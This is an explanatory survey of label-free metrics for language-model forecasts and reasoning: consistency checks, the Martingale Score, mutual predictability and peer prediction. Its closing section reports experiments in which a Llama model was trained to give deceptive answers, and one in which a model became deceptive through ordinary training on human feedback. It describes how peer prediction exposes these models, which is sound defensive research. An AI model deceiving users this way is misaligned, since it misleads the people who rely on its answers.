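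The metric is the profit a trader can guarantee per dollar staked at fixed prices. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a return in either of those ranges. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. The trader stakes a third of a dollar on each of the three bets, buying the first two and selling the third, and makes 0.0334/3 = 0.011 dollars whatever happens. The metric also equals the smallest correction that would make the forecasts consistent, measured by the largest change to any one of them.

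Average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures were nevertheless very similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91.

This is higher than the combined correlations from 2024, but there are two reasons to discount it. First, some models had training cutoffs after the test period. A model that had memorized a stock's return would be both consistent and accurate, which would strengthen the correlation, although the narrow range of Brier scores suggests that this didn't happen much. Second, a day's return is mostly unpredictable, so a model can do about as well as possible by turning the 60 returns it is given into sensible frequencies. The test may measure careful arithmetic more than knowledge of the world.

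Inconsistency may explain some of the differences in accuracy. If a model's forecasts for an event and its negation are both 0.2 too high, correcting them lowers its average Brier score by 0.04, which is twice the range across the fifteen models. The typical effect must be smaller, because the metric depends on the worst-fitting of the 14 events. Inconsistency may still account for a meaningful part of the error in models as inconsistent as Mistral Small, but its effect on GPT-OSS-120B is negligible.

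Andrews and Sarkar also found that small changes to the prompt affected consistency. GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less consistent when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning, and much less consistent when the user offered a gut feeling of 70%. Adding a real news headline about the company also made it less consistent. They caution that a different prompt might change the ranking of the fifteen models. The scores also depend on which events the researcher includes, because adding events can raise the guaranteed profit but not lower it. Two models should therefore be compared only on the same questions.

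GPT-OSS-120B gave the same probability in all five runs for 95% of questions, yet its answers to related questions conflicted. Repeated sampling would have missed nearly all of these conflicts.

### Finding unreliable answers from one model

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tests whether violations reveal which of a model's forecasts to doubt, using made-up cases in which the right probability can be calculated exactly. In one, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each has been right before. Separate questions ask for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one source is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful or careless. The correct answers satisfy the expected-evidence rule:

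0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash put 90 to 95 such cases to seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and compared each direct answer with the one implied by the model's other answers. The gap between the two is in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for a probability near 50%. Larger gaps went with larger errors in all seven models (Spearman correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Answers with a gap above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of answers with a gap below 0.1.

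If two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) develops a similar argument for calibration. Suppose a model's forecasts average 0.6 on a thousand statements and 0.6 on their negations. Exactly half of these two thousand statements are true, so we know without checking any outcomes that the model overestimates by 0.1 on average. Both arguments set only a minimum on the error.

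The check is least useful for the most consistent models. GPT-6.1 Sol had a gap above 0.5 in two of 130 comparisons, and Opus 5.5 in four, so a researcher using that cutoff would flag few of their answers and miss the errors both models made in the rest.

A large gap also doesn't show which estimate to use. When the gap was large, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to see whether the gaps were stable. Gemini and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap of 0.26, but GLM's gaps mostly averaged out across the wordings, while many of Gemini's remained. Averaging answers across wordings would therefore help much more with GLM.

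### Correcting the forecasts

If inconsistency caused most of a forecaster's errors, making its forecasts consistent would make them much more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this on a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. They used recent questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting benchmark, and had a language model write related questions for each one.

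| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules about exhaustive alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have an untrained language model reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same event | −6.6% | −42% |

Averaging improved accuracy more than the two methods that removed every violation, even though it left more than half of the violations in place. One of those two methods made accuracy worse. Paleka and colleagues had seen something similar with their ArbitrageForecaster, which became more consistent without reliably becoming more accurate.

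Moving inconsistent forecasts to the nearest consistent ones always improves the total Brier score across a set of related questions, but it can worsen the score on an individual question. For example, if a forecaster gives 0.6 to both A and not-A, and A happens, moving both to 0.5 raises the squared error on A from 0.16 to 0.25.

Yuan and colleagues achieved their largest reduction in the Brier score, 9.3%, with a model trained to reconcile forecasts using the forecaster's written reasoning as well as its probabilities. Without the reasoning, the reduction was only 2.7%, so most of the improvement depended on the evidence and arguments behind the forecasts. A contradiction can be a reason to re-examine that evidence, but the probabilities alone rarely show which of them is wrong.

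### Coherence in human forecasters

Researchers studied the same question in people well before language models could forecast. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) notes that even experts give incoherent probabilities, which makes a simple average of their forecasts hard to justify. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) combine people's forecasts by giving more weight to those whose answers to related questions are more consistent with each other.

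Suppose Ann gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.3, while Ben gives them 0.4 and 0.9. Ben's answers add up to 1.3, so we move them to the nearest consistent pair, 0.25 and 0.75. A simple average of the two forecasts for the event is 0.475. If we give Ben a quarter of Ann's weight because he was inconsistent, the average rises to 0.61. This is an improvement only if inconsistent people tend to know less about the event.

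Forecasters whose probabilities are more coherent are often more accurate, at least enough for coherence weighting, which gives them more weight, to help. It has improved group forecasts about sports and economics, and later work extended it to elections and general knowledge. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied a related method to nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about events connected with the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by two measures of their likely credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than making the forecasts consistent without weights.

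Coherence weighting is attractive because it doesn't require a record of each person's past forecasts. Olson and Karvetski (2013), in *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting*, measured coherence with only two extra judgments for each probability of interest. However, an improved average is modest evidence about individuals. Weighting by coherence can improve a large group's forecast even if coherence correlates only weakly with accuracy, because many small adjustments add up. The most coherent person in the group is therefore not necessarily the one to trust.

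The human evidence also helps explain why some checks are more informative than others. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes research in which people's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to about 1, but their probabilities for three or more exhaustive alternatives add up to more than 1. Someone could therefore do well on a negation check but badly when asked about each of five candidates in an election. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar difference in GPT-5.1, whose average squared violation was nearly five times as large for sets of several alternatives as for negations.

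## Predictable belief updates and the Martingale Score

The logical checks in the previous section compare forecasts a model makes at one time, but the expected-evidence rule also limits how a forecast should change over time. In the reactor test example, a forecast of 0.6 is equally likely to rise to 0.8 or fall to 0.4, so nobody can predict the direction of the change from the starting forecast. This is the martingale property, and the Martingale Score M measures how far a model departs from it across many questions.

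### From the property to a slope

Call a reasoner's belief before some piece of evidence b₀ and her belief afterwards b₁. Her starting belief should be the average of the values that b₁ might take, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If Δb is the change b₁ − b₀, its expected value given b₀ is therefore zero:

E[Δb | b₀] = 0.

To test this, He and colleagues collect starting beliefs and changes from many questions and fit a straight line,

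Δb = β₀ + M × b₀ + error.

M is the least-squares slope, which is the covariance of Δb and b₀ divided by the variance of b₀. If changes average zero at every starting belief, the covariance and M are both zero, apart from chance variation. If M is 0.1, the average change is 0.06 higher for beliefs that start at 0.8 than for beliefs that start at 0.2. He et al. call a positive slope "belief entrenchment".

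The property can fail even when the slope is zero. If a system raises every belief by ten percentage points, its changes are completely predictable but don't depend on the starting belief, so M is zero and the error appears only in the constant β₀. A positive slope also doesn't mean that every belief moves further in its original direction. If beliefs of 0.2 rise to 0.25 and beliefs of 0.8 rise to 0.95, M is 0.10/0.6 ≈ 0.17, although the lower beliefs moved towards the middle.

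### Measuring beliefs with a judge model

Language models often state probabilities that don't match their real confidence, so He and colleagues have a second model, usually GPT-4o, act as a judge and infer beliefs from the written reasoning. The model under test separates its steps with blank lines. The judge receives the question and the full list of steps, with an empty step added at the start to represent the belief before any reasoning. For each step, the judge fills in a probability that the answer is "yes".

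The judge, GPT-4o, is instructed to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". M therefore measures how the reasoning changes the judge's belief, which may differ from how it changes the model's. If a model becomes more confident in a conclusion because of arguments that GPT-4o rates as weak, the judge may record almost no change. He and colleagues defend using expressed beliefs by arguing that they are closer to what users take from a model's answers.

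Belief ratings from three other language models had correlations of 0.75 to 0.78 with GPT-4o's, and those from two people, who rated 20 and 18 problems, had correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. These correlations compare levels of belief, but M depends on much smaller changes between steps. Two judges could agree that the belief should be about 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another without agreeing on whether a particular argument should raise or lower either belief.

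### The experiments

He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on forecasting questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, opinions from r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept conference papers. For the paper decisions, the model played the area chair, who makes the decision, and read the abstract and the arguments in the reviews and rebuttals.

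Each model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself. It had no system prompt, a critical-thinking prompt to consider that it might be wrong, or a "prior-conforming" prompt to argue only for its existing belief. There were 108 combinations, half with chain of thought and half with debate, and each covered more than 100 questions.

M was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought combinations and significantly above zero in 48. He et al. report averages of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. The paper-review figure matches the average of the absolute scores, while the signed average is 0.057.

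These slopes are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can compound. A model that starts at 0.7 and moves 10.3% further from 0.5 at each of five steps would end at 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.103⁵ = 0.83. At the forecasting average of 3.7% per step, it would end at 0.74.

The prompts provide a useful test of the metric, because a model that argues only for its existing belief should become more entrenched. Averaging the published chain-of-thought scores across the six models gives:

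| Questions | Critical-thinking prompt | No prompt | Prior-conforming prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| Paper review | 0.087 | 0.086 | −0.002 |

The scores follow the expected order in forecasting. On r/ChangeMyView the differences are small, and in paper review the prompt that demands entrenchment has the lowest average. All three negative chain-of-thought scores came from this combination, and two were significant. M therefore failed to detect entrenchment in paper review, even though the researchers had asked for it. One-sided arguments about a paper may have failed to persuade GPT-4o, the judge, and instead moved its belief back towards the middle.

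The results for debate were also mixed. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative and none was significantly different from zero. He et al. conclude from a regression over all their data that debate reduces entrenchment. But the debate scores for paper review were all positive and averaged 0.143, more than double the chain-of-thought average.

DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained specifically for long reasoning, was significantly less entrenched than the others. Its average chain-of-thought score on r/ChangeMyView was 0.051, compared with 0.093 to 0.131 for the other models. Some of this gap could come from how models divide their reasoning into steps. If one model makes five updates with an M of 0.103, and another makes the same total movement in ten, the second model's M is only 0.05. The same problem affects comparisons between chain of thought and debate,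 because one debate turn may contain much more argument than one step in a chain.

### The link with accuracy

He and colleagues checked the metric against labels by comparing the absolute value of M with the Brier score. Each data point was one combination of model, prompt, reasoning method and question type, so the comparison is between set-ups, not individual answers. Larger absolute values were associated with worse Brier scores. For chain of thought on forecasting questions, the fitted line gives a Brier score slightly better than 0.25 when M is zero and slightly worse when it reaches 0.04.

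The association remained in regressions that controlled for the kind of question, the reasoning method, the model and the prompt. This rules out some simple explanations, such as one weak model being both entrenched and inaccurate on everything. But a cause that varies within those categories could still produce the association. For example, a model might lack relevant knowledge about one set of questions, and be both entrenched and inaccurate on them as a result.

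The paper is inconsistent about how far the link extends. The caption of the figure that plots the two scores claims a positive correlation "across all setups", but the limitations section acknowledges that the study doesn't demonstrate the correlation for paper review, and attributes this to noise in acceptance decisions. That explanation is plausible, since the judgments of two committees that independently reviewed the same papers at another conference had a correlation of only 0.58. But it still leaves forecasting as the only individual domain in which the study shows the link.

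Using the absolute value also treats over-reaction and entrenchment as equally bad, and it turns random error into apparent bias. DeepSeek V3's debate score of −0.093 in forecasting was not significantly different from zero, so the standard error must have been close to 0.05 or higher. With a standard error of 0.05, a system whose true M is zero would have an average absolute score of 0.04, the level at which the fitted line for chain of thought starts to predict forecasts worse than a constant 50%.

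The forecasts in these experiments were also poor, with Brier scores near 0.25. When a model has almost no information about the outcome, becoming more confident usually makes its forecasts worse, so we would expect a positive M to go with a bad Brier score. The relationship could be different for a model whose initial forecasts are usually right.

### The same updates can help or hurt

An invented example shows how much depends on whether the model's initial beliefs are right. Suppose a model starts at 0.6 on half its questions and at 0.4 on the other half. After reasoning, every 0.6 becomes 0.75 and every 0.4 becomes 0.25. The changes, +0.15 and −0.15, differ by 0.30, and the starting beliefs differ by 0.2, so M = 0.30/0.2 = 1.5, far above any score in the experiments.

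Now suppose the side that the model favours turns out to be right 80% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.200 before the reasoning and 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 0.75² = 0.1625 afterwards. If the favoured side is right only half the time, the same changes make the score worse:

| How often the favoured side is right | Brier score before | Brier score after | M |
|---|---|---|---|
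| 80% | 0.200 | 0.1625 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.260 | 0.3125 | 1.5 |

A researcher without labels sees identical data in both cases. The reasoning helps if the favoured side is right more than 67.5% of the time, the midpoint between 60% and 75%, but the researcher can't tell from the beliefs alone whether it is.

This problem doesn't depend on the size of the slope. If a prior of 0.6 became 0.61 and a prior of 0.4 became 0.39, M would be 0.1, about the average on r/ChangeMyView. These updates would improve the Brier score if the favoured side were right more than 60.5% of the time and worsen it if the favoured side were right less often.

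The high M does prove that some of the model's beliefs are miscalibrated. Among the questions that start at 0.6 and end at 0.75, the share with the answer "yes" can't be both 60% and 75%, so either the starting or the final beliefs must be off by at least 7.5 percentage points. In the 80% case, the starting beliefs are too cautious, and the reasoning partly corrects them. In the 50% case, the model starts slightly overconfident and becomes much more so.

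Only the second case fits the usual meaning of entrenchment. In the first, a model makes an underconfident guess and then confirms by reasoning that the guess was right, as a person might when checking a sum. An ideal reasoner would have done that reasoning before giving a first answer, but we ask language models to reason because their immediate answers don't use all the information available to them.

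The best reply from He et al. is their forecasting data, which indicate which case is more common. Larger absolute scores went with worse accuracy, even after controlling for the model and the prompt, so the models in their experiments were apparently closer to the second case. The prior-conforming prompt also raised M in forecasting, as it should have. This is reasonable evidence against the charitable explanation for these models on these questions. But it depends on labels, and a researcher can't use it to interpret a score in another domain without assuming that first impressions there are about as reliable.

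Another result in their paper seems to favour the first case. On average, the models' beliefs moved slightly closer to the truth as they reasoned, although M was positive in nearly every chain-of-thought combination. But He and colleagues measured closeness by absolute error, which rewards overconfidence. If the favoured side is right 60% of the time, raising its probability from 0.6 to 0.75 lowers the average absolute error from 0.48 to 0.45 but worsens the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.26. The movement towards the truth therefore doesn't show that the updates improved the forecasts.

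A system that never changes its beliefs gets the best possible score, an M of zero. It gets this score even if it gives 95% to a hundred false claims and 5% to a hundred true ones, and keeps those numbers whatever anyone tells it. Such a system is completely entrenched in the everyday sense of the word. He and colleagues choose domains with evidence that could change a reasonable person's mind, which makes a refusal to update easier to notice, but M doesn't measure it. Researchers should therefore report both the slope and how much beliefs moved.

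### Errors in the measured beliefs

Random errors in the judge's ratings push M below zero, even for a perfect reasoner. Suppose a model's true belief stays at 0.5, but the judge rates the starting belief at 0.55. The next rating will probably be lower, so the model will seem to have retreated from a high belief. If the first rating is too low, the next will probably be higher. Over many questions, this produces a negative slope.

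*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* works out the size of the effect. If the measured belief is the true belief plus independent noise with variance σ², a rational reasoner's measured slope is

−σ² / (Var(b₀) + σ²),

where Var(b₀) is the variance of the true starting beliefs. If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the noise has one of 0.05, this is −0.0025/0.065, or about −0.04.

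That is as large as the average forecasting score and has the opposite sign. With this much noise, a measured slope of 0.037 would correspond to a true slope of 0.078. Independent noise therefore can't explain the positive scores He and colleagues found, and would mean that they underestimated the entrenchment.

The biochemistry paper proposes a correction that uses three successive beliefs. It replaces the ordinary slope with

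Cov(Δb, earlier belief) / Cov(current belief, earlier belief),

where Δb is the change from the current belief to the next. The noise in the earlier belief has no connection with the noise in the other two, so it cancels out on average. To test the formula, the researchers simulated a perfect Bayesian and added noise to its beliefs in 300 artificial runs. The ordinary slope was −0.035, close to the predicted −0.040. The corrected slope was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.007.

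This correction requires errors that are independent from one step to the next. That may not be true of He and colleagues' judge, because it rates all the steps of a problem in one response. If it overrates the probability of "yes" on a question, it will probably do so at every step. Such an error cancels out of the change in belief, so it doesn't push M below zero, but it does shrink the slope by making the starting beliefs look more varied than they are.

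The format could also raise M. The judge is instructed to base each belief only on the steps so far, but its input contains the whole chain. If the reasoning ends in a confident "yes", the judge may set the first belief a little too high. The starting beliefs would then partly reflect later changes, and high starting beliefs would seem to predict rises.

Suppose a rational reasoner's true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and its updates have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the judge places each starting belief a fifth of the way towards the final one, M is about 0.025. If the updates instead have a standard deviation of 0.2, M is about 0.10. These hypothetical scores are similar in size to the reported ones, so even mild hindsight bias in the judge could matter. Agreement between judges can't rule this out, because the other models and the human raters did the task in the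 same way. Revealing the steps to the judge one at a time would be a simple check.

### When a rational reasoner's updates look predictable

Even with perfect measurements, a reasoner can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still update in ways an observer can predict, because the martingale property concerns the reasoner's own expectations. If an observer averages her belief changes over many questions, the result depends on how often each kind of evidence actually arrives, which may differ from how often she expected it.

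Suppose a woman thinks the fusion plant has a 0.6 probability of running on time. She thinks she is four times as likely to meet an argument for the plant if it will run on time than if it won't, and four times as likely to meet an argument against it if it won't than if it will. By Bayes' rule, an argument for the plant raises her probability to 0.86, and an argument against lowers it to 0.27. She expects to meet an argument for the plant 56% of the time, so her expected probability after the update is 0.60, the same as before, as it should be. But if she reads only newsletters that share her views, so that 90% of the arguments she meets are in favour, and she still updates by the same amounts, her average probability afterwards is 0.80.

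She applies Bayes' rule correctly in every case but is mistaken about where her evidence comes from. A language model could make the same mistake if it mostly generates arguments for the side it already leans towards and treats each one as independent evidence.

*The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) shows that, for a yes-or-no question and a starting belief strictly between 0 and 1, any pattern of later beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule under some view of how the evidence arises. The usual condition, that the average later belief equals the starting belief, applies only when reasoners are right about how often each kind of evidence occurs. Molavi's later version of the argument, *Misspecified Bayesianism*, also distinguishes Bayesians with correct models of their evidence from those with incorrect ones.

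He et al. cite Molavi's work for the claim that the martingale property is "the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality". Molavi's theorem supports this claim only with the added assumption about evidence. A positive M may therefore come from faulty updating, a mistaken view of the evidence, or both. This distinction matters less for truth-seeking than for the theory of rationality, because someone who reads one-sided newsletters without allowing for their slant still becomes more confident than she should be.

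Economists have developed another test from the same property. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) compares how much a person's belief moves with how much more certain she becomes. It defines movement as the sum of squared changes in her belief, and uncertainty as p(1 − p) for a belief of p. For a Bayesian, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average.

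For example, someone about to see two fair coin tosses gives two heads a probability of 0.25, so her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, her belief rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, her belief drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty that the tosses remove.

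In the earlier example, where 0.6 becomes 0.75, the movement is 0.15² = 0.0225 and uncertainty falls by 0.24 − 0.1875 = 0.0525, so the model gains more certainty than its movement justifies. This test can also detect some errors that M misses. If beliefs of 0.6 and 0.8 both rise by 0.1, M is zero, but uncertainty falls by an average of 0.05 while movement is only 0.01.

Both tests can miss violations of the martingale property. In a 2019 draft of the article, Augenblick and Rabin point out that their test wouldn't reject a set of beliefs that all moved from 0.5 to 0.75, although this is plainly a violation. M can't be computed for such a set, because the starting beliefs don't vary. Opposite errors can also cancel in an average, such as when a reasoner over-reacts to weak evidence and under-reacts to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*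 (2021) therefore describes how to check whether excess movement depends on the strength of the evidence.

Augenblick and Rabin say that their equality holds whatever process produces the evidence. This is consistent with Molavi's result because the researcher running the test doesn't need to know how the evidence arises, but the reasoner must have a correct view of it. A reasoner with a wrong view can fail the test while following Bayes' rule.

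### Newer reasoning models

He et al. didn't systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and they looked only at how models respond to their own reasoning, without any search for new evidence. The biochemistry paper, from September 2026, addresses both gaps. It applies M to five newer models: GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models' tasks included finding the best combination of ingredients in a chemical reaction and the best amino acids in a protein. In each of ten rounds, they chose a batch of experiments and saw the results before choosing the next.

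A judge model, GPT-5-mini, used 13,484 reasoning traces to estimate the probability each model assigned to each option being in the best combination. The researchers also inferred the models' beliefs from their choice of experiments. The two measures correlated at 0.76, which is some evidence that the judge's estimates didn't simply reflect its own view of the options.

M was negative at every step, even after the correction for noise, and beliefs moved more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. The researchers conclude that the models over-reacted to new data and weren't entrenched in their prior beliefs. The first update was about three times the size of later ones.

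The models over-reacted to a similar degree whether the prompt named the real chemicals, replaced their names with generic labels, or disguised the task as a puzzle about things such as cars and birds. This suggests that the over-reaction doesn't depend on how much chemistry a model knows.

Augenblick and Rabin found a similar tendency in people. In a dataset of more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Both groups were responding to new outside information, whereas the models in He and colleagues' chain-of-thought experiments were mostly responding to arguments they had just written. The sign of M may therefore depend more on where the new material comes from than on the model, but no experiment has yet given the same models both tasks.

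A negative slope is as ambiguous as a positive one. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9 on some questions and 0.1 on others, then moves to 0.7 and 0.3 after seeing data, so M is −0.5. If the side it favours is right 70% of the time, its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21, because the apparent over-reaction corrects a starting belief that was too confident. According to the biochemistry paper, an agent can satisfy the martingale property and still choose experiments badly, or violate it and choose them well.

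## How well answers predict one another

To measure mutual predictability, the judge model estimates how strongly each of a model's answers suggests the others. This can reveal conflicts between answers to different questions, which the Martingale Score can't detect because it tracks the model's belief about each question separately. Unlike the logical checks on forecasts, mutual predictability doesn't require a known rule connecting the questions.

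### Scoring a set of answers

Suppose a model answers "yes" to three questions: whether reactor costs will fall, whether regulators will license reactors quickly, and whether a fusion plant will run before 2040. The judge sees two of the answers at a time and gives a probability for the hidden one. The table compares these answers with a set that differs only in the last one:

| Hidden answer | Judge's probability if the plant answer is "yes" | Judge's probability if the plant answer is "no" |
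|---|---|---|
| Costs will fall | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Licensing will be quick | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Plant before 2040 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sum of logarithms (base 2) | −0.99 | −5.64 |

The best possible score is 0. The "no" lowers the score in every row because it is hard to predict from the other two answers and makes them harder to predict. The score does not depend on whether anyone will build the plant. If pessimistic answers are just as easy for the judge to predict from one another, three "no"s will also score −0.99.

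Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method from Wen and colleagues, uses this score to label a set of claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems. It searches for the "true" and "false" labels that best predict one another without breaking logical rules. For example, two solutions to the same problem can't both be true if they reach different answers. A hundred claims have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, so ICM can't try them all. Instead, it improves the labels a little at a time. This is called hill climbing, and it can get stuck on a set that no small change would improve.

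Models fine-tuned on ICM's labels have matched models fine-tuned on correct labels when the training sets were small (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*). The information about which labels are correct has to come from the judge's own training. For example, a judge trained on a lot of correct mathematics can probably predict correct labels from one another more easily than incorrect ones.

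### Contrast-Consistent Search

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an earlier method that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for truth in a model's internal activations. Researchers ask whether a claim is true, append "yes" in one version and "no" in another, and record the activations for each. They then train a probe, without labels, to give the two versions confident and opposite scores, such as 0.9 and 0.1.

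Features other than truth can also change when "no" replaces "yes". If the prompt mentions that Alice believes the claim, a probe can get a perfect score by checking whether the answer agrees with Alice. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS could easily settle on such features instead of correctness.

CCS also does not determine which of the two sides means "true". In their tests, Canavan and colleagues chose the side with the higher AUROC, which requires labels. A researcher without labels would have to find another way to choose, and the wrong choice would turn an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

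### Comparing predictability with human ratings

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* extends mutual predictability from yes-or-no answers to free text. It compares models' scores with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. It reports that the scores and ratings have a surprisingly strong correlation, and that differences in question type, answer length and style don't explain it.

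LMArena ratings record human preference, so they are only another proxy for truth. People may prefer a wrong answer because it is confident and well organised. If predictability had a correlation of 0.8 with the ratings, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy, the correlation between predictability and accuracy could be anything from 0 to 0.96.

The correlation also depends on the judge. It was strongest with base models, which are trained only to predict text, weaker with models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, and weakest with chat models, which are trained to follow instructions. The correlation increased with the judge's size for base models and decreased for the other two kinds.

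Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe a similar comparison in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, using Qwen3 judges to score eight models' answers to open-ended research questions on a measure closely related to mutual predictability. The three kinds of judge performed about equally well at small sizes, but their performance diverged as size increased. With only eight models, even a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.96, so some of the differences between judges could be due to chance.

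The essay suggests that pretraining and reasoning training target truth, while chat training targets what people prefer. But if chat training taught the judges about human preferences, we might expect their scores to agree more closely with ratings based on those preferences. Chat training may instead distort the probabilities a model assigns to other models' text, which would make the model a worse judge whatever the ratings measure.

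Another metric in the essay measured how much an answer helped a second model predict the results of relevant web searches. It had no correlation with LMArena ratings. The suspected cause is accidental patterns in individual words, which affect a model's probabilities even when the ideas are unrelated. Mutual predictability relies on the same kind of probability, so it could have this problem with other questions or judges.

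### Peer prediction

Peer prediction compares several participants' answers to the same question. Economists developed it to reward people for reporting honestly when nobody can check their answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, ICLR 2026) applies it to language models.

To score one participant, the source, they choose another participant as the target. A third model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's answer. The source earns

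log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

Suppose two participants each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, their errors are independent, and "yes" and "no" start out equally likely. They agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the source says "yes", the expert raises its probability that the target will say "yes" from 0.5 to 0.68. The source then earns ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 if the target says "yes" and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 if it says "no". If the target is honest, the source's average score depends on its strategy:

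| Source's strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what it thinks | 0.07 |
| Always say "yes" | −0.07 |
| Report the opposite of what it thinks | −0.21 |

Honesty earns more than lying in this example because the other participant is honest. If both report the opposite of what they think, they still agree 68% of the time and earn 0.07. The formal result guarantees that nobody gains by being the only one to lie and that no other equilibrium earns participants more than honesty, but another may earn them the same.

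The guarantee requires a common prior, meaning that all participants and experts agree on how likely each combination of answers is. Qiu, Carroll and Allen relax this with a second theorem for large, diverse groups. It requires at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

participants and as many experts. I₀ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L₀ limits how far priors can differ, ε is the most that anyone could gain by lying, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With four possible answers, I₀ + L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 720 of each. The main experiments used four participants and one expert, so their results can't rely on this guarantee.

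Shared training data may help give models a common prior, but it also produces shared errors, which raise the score. Peer prediction therefore rewards models for honestly reporting a misconception they share. If the two participants in the example made exactly the same errors, they would score ln 2 ≈ 0.69, ten times as much as before, without being right any more often.

### Honesty and correctness in the ICLR experiments

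Qiu, Carroll and Allen used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and had models write out their reasoning. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to favour answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Asking a seven-billion-parameter model to grade the answers directly worked less well.

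They also report that small experts are better at exposing deception by large participants. They explain that a capable expert can often work out the answer itself, while a weak one depends on the source, so a misleading source harms its predictions more. The trend held when they used honest and deceptive models from three families in equal numbers, and when they tested a model that had become deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback.

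The relationship with size was less simple in another of their experiments. They paired six experts with honest and deceptive versions of six models and counted how often the honest version scored higher. Averaged over the six models, the rate was 70% for the smallest expert, SmolLM-360M, and 74% for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two largest. It was only 58% for Qwen2.5-3B and 62% for Mistral-7B.

Detecting a model that has been told to deceive is also easier than detecting an honest mistake. These are the correlations between scores and the correctness of individual answers:

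| Method | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction, by size of expert | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Direct grading, by size of judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Qiu, Carroll and Allen attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. This can't be the main reason, because even such a comparison would give a correlation of 0.80 if half the answers were right and a score with a bell-shaped distribution separated them perfectly. If half were right and the scores in each group had bell-shaped distributions of equal width, correlations of 0.19 and −0.16 would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.61 and 0.41. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones.

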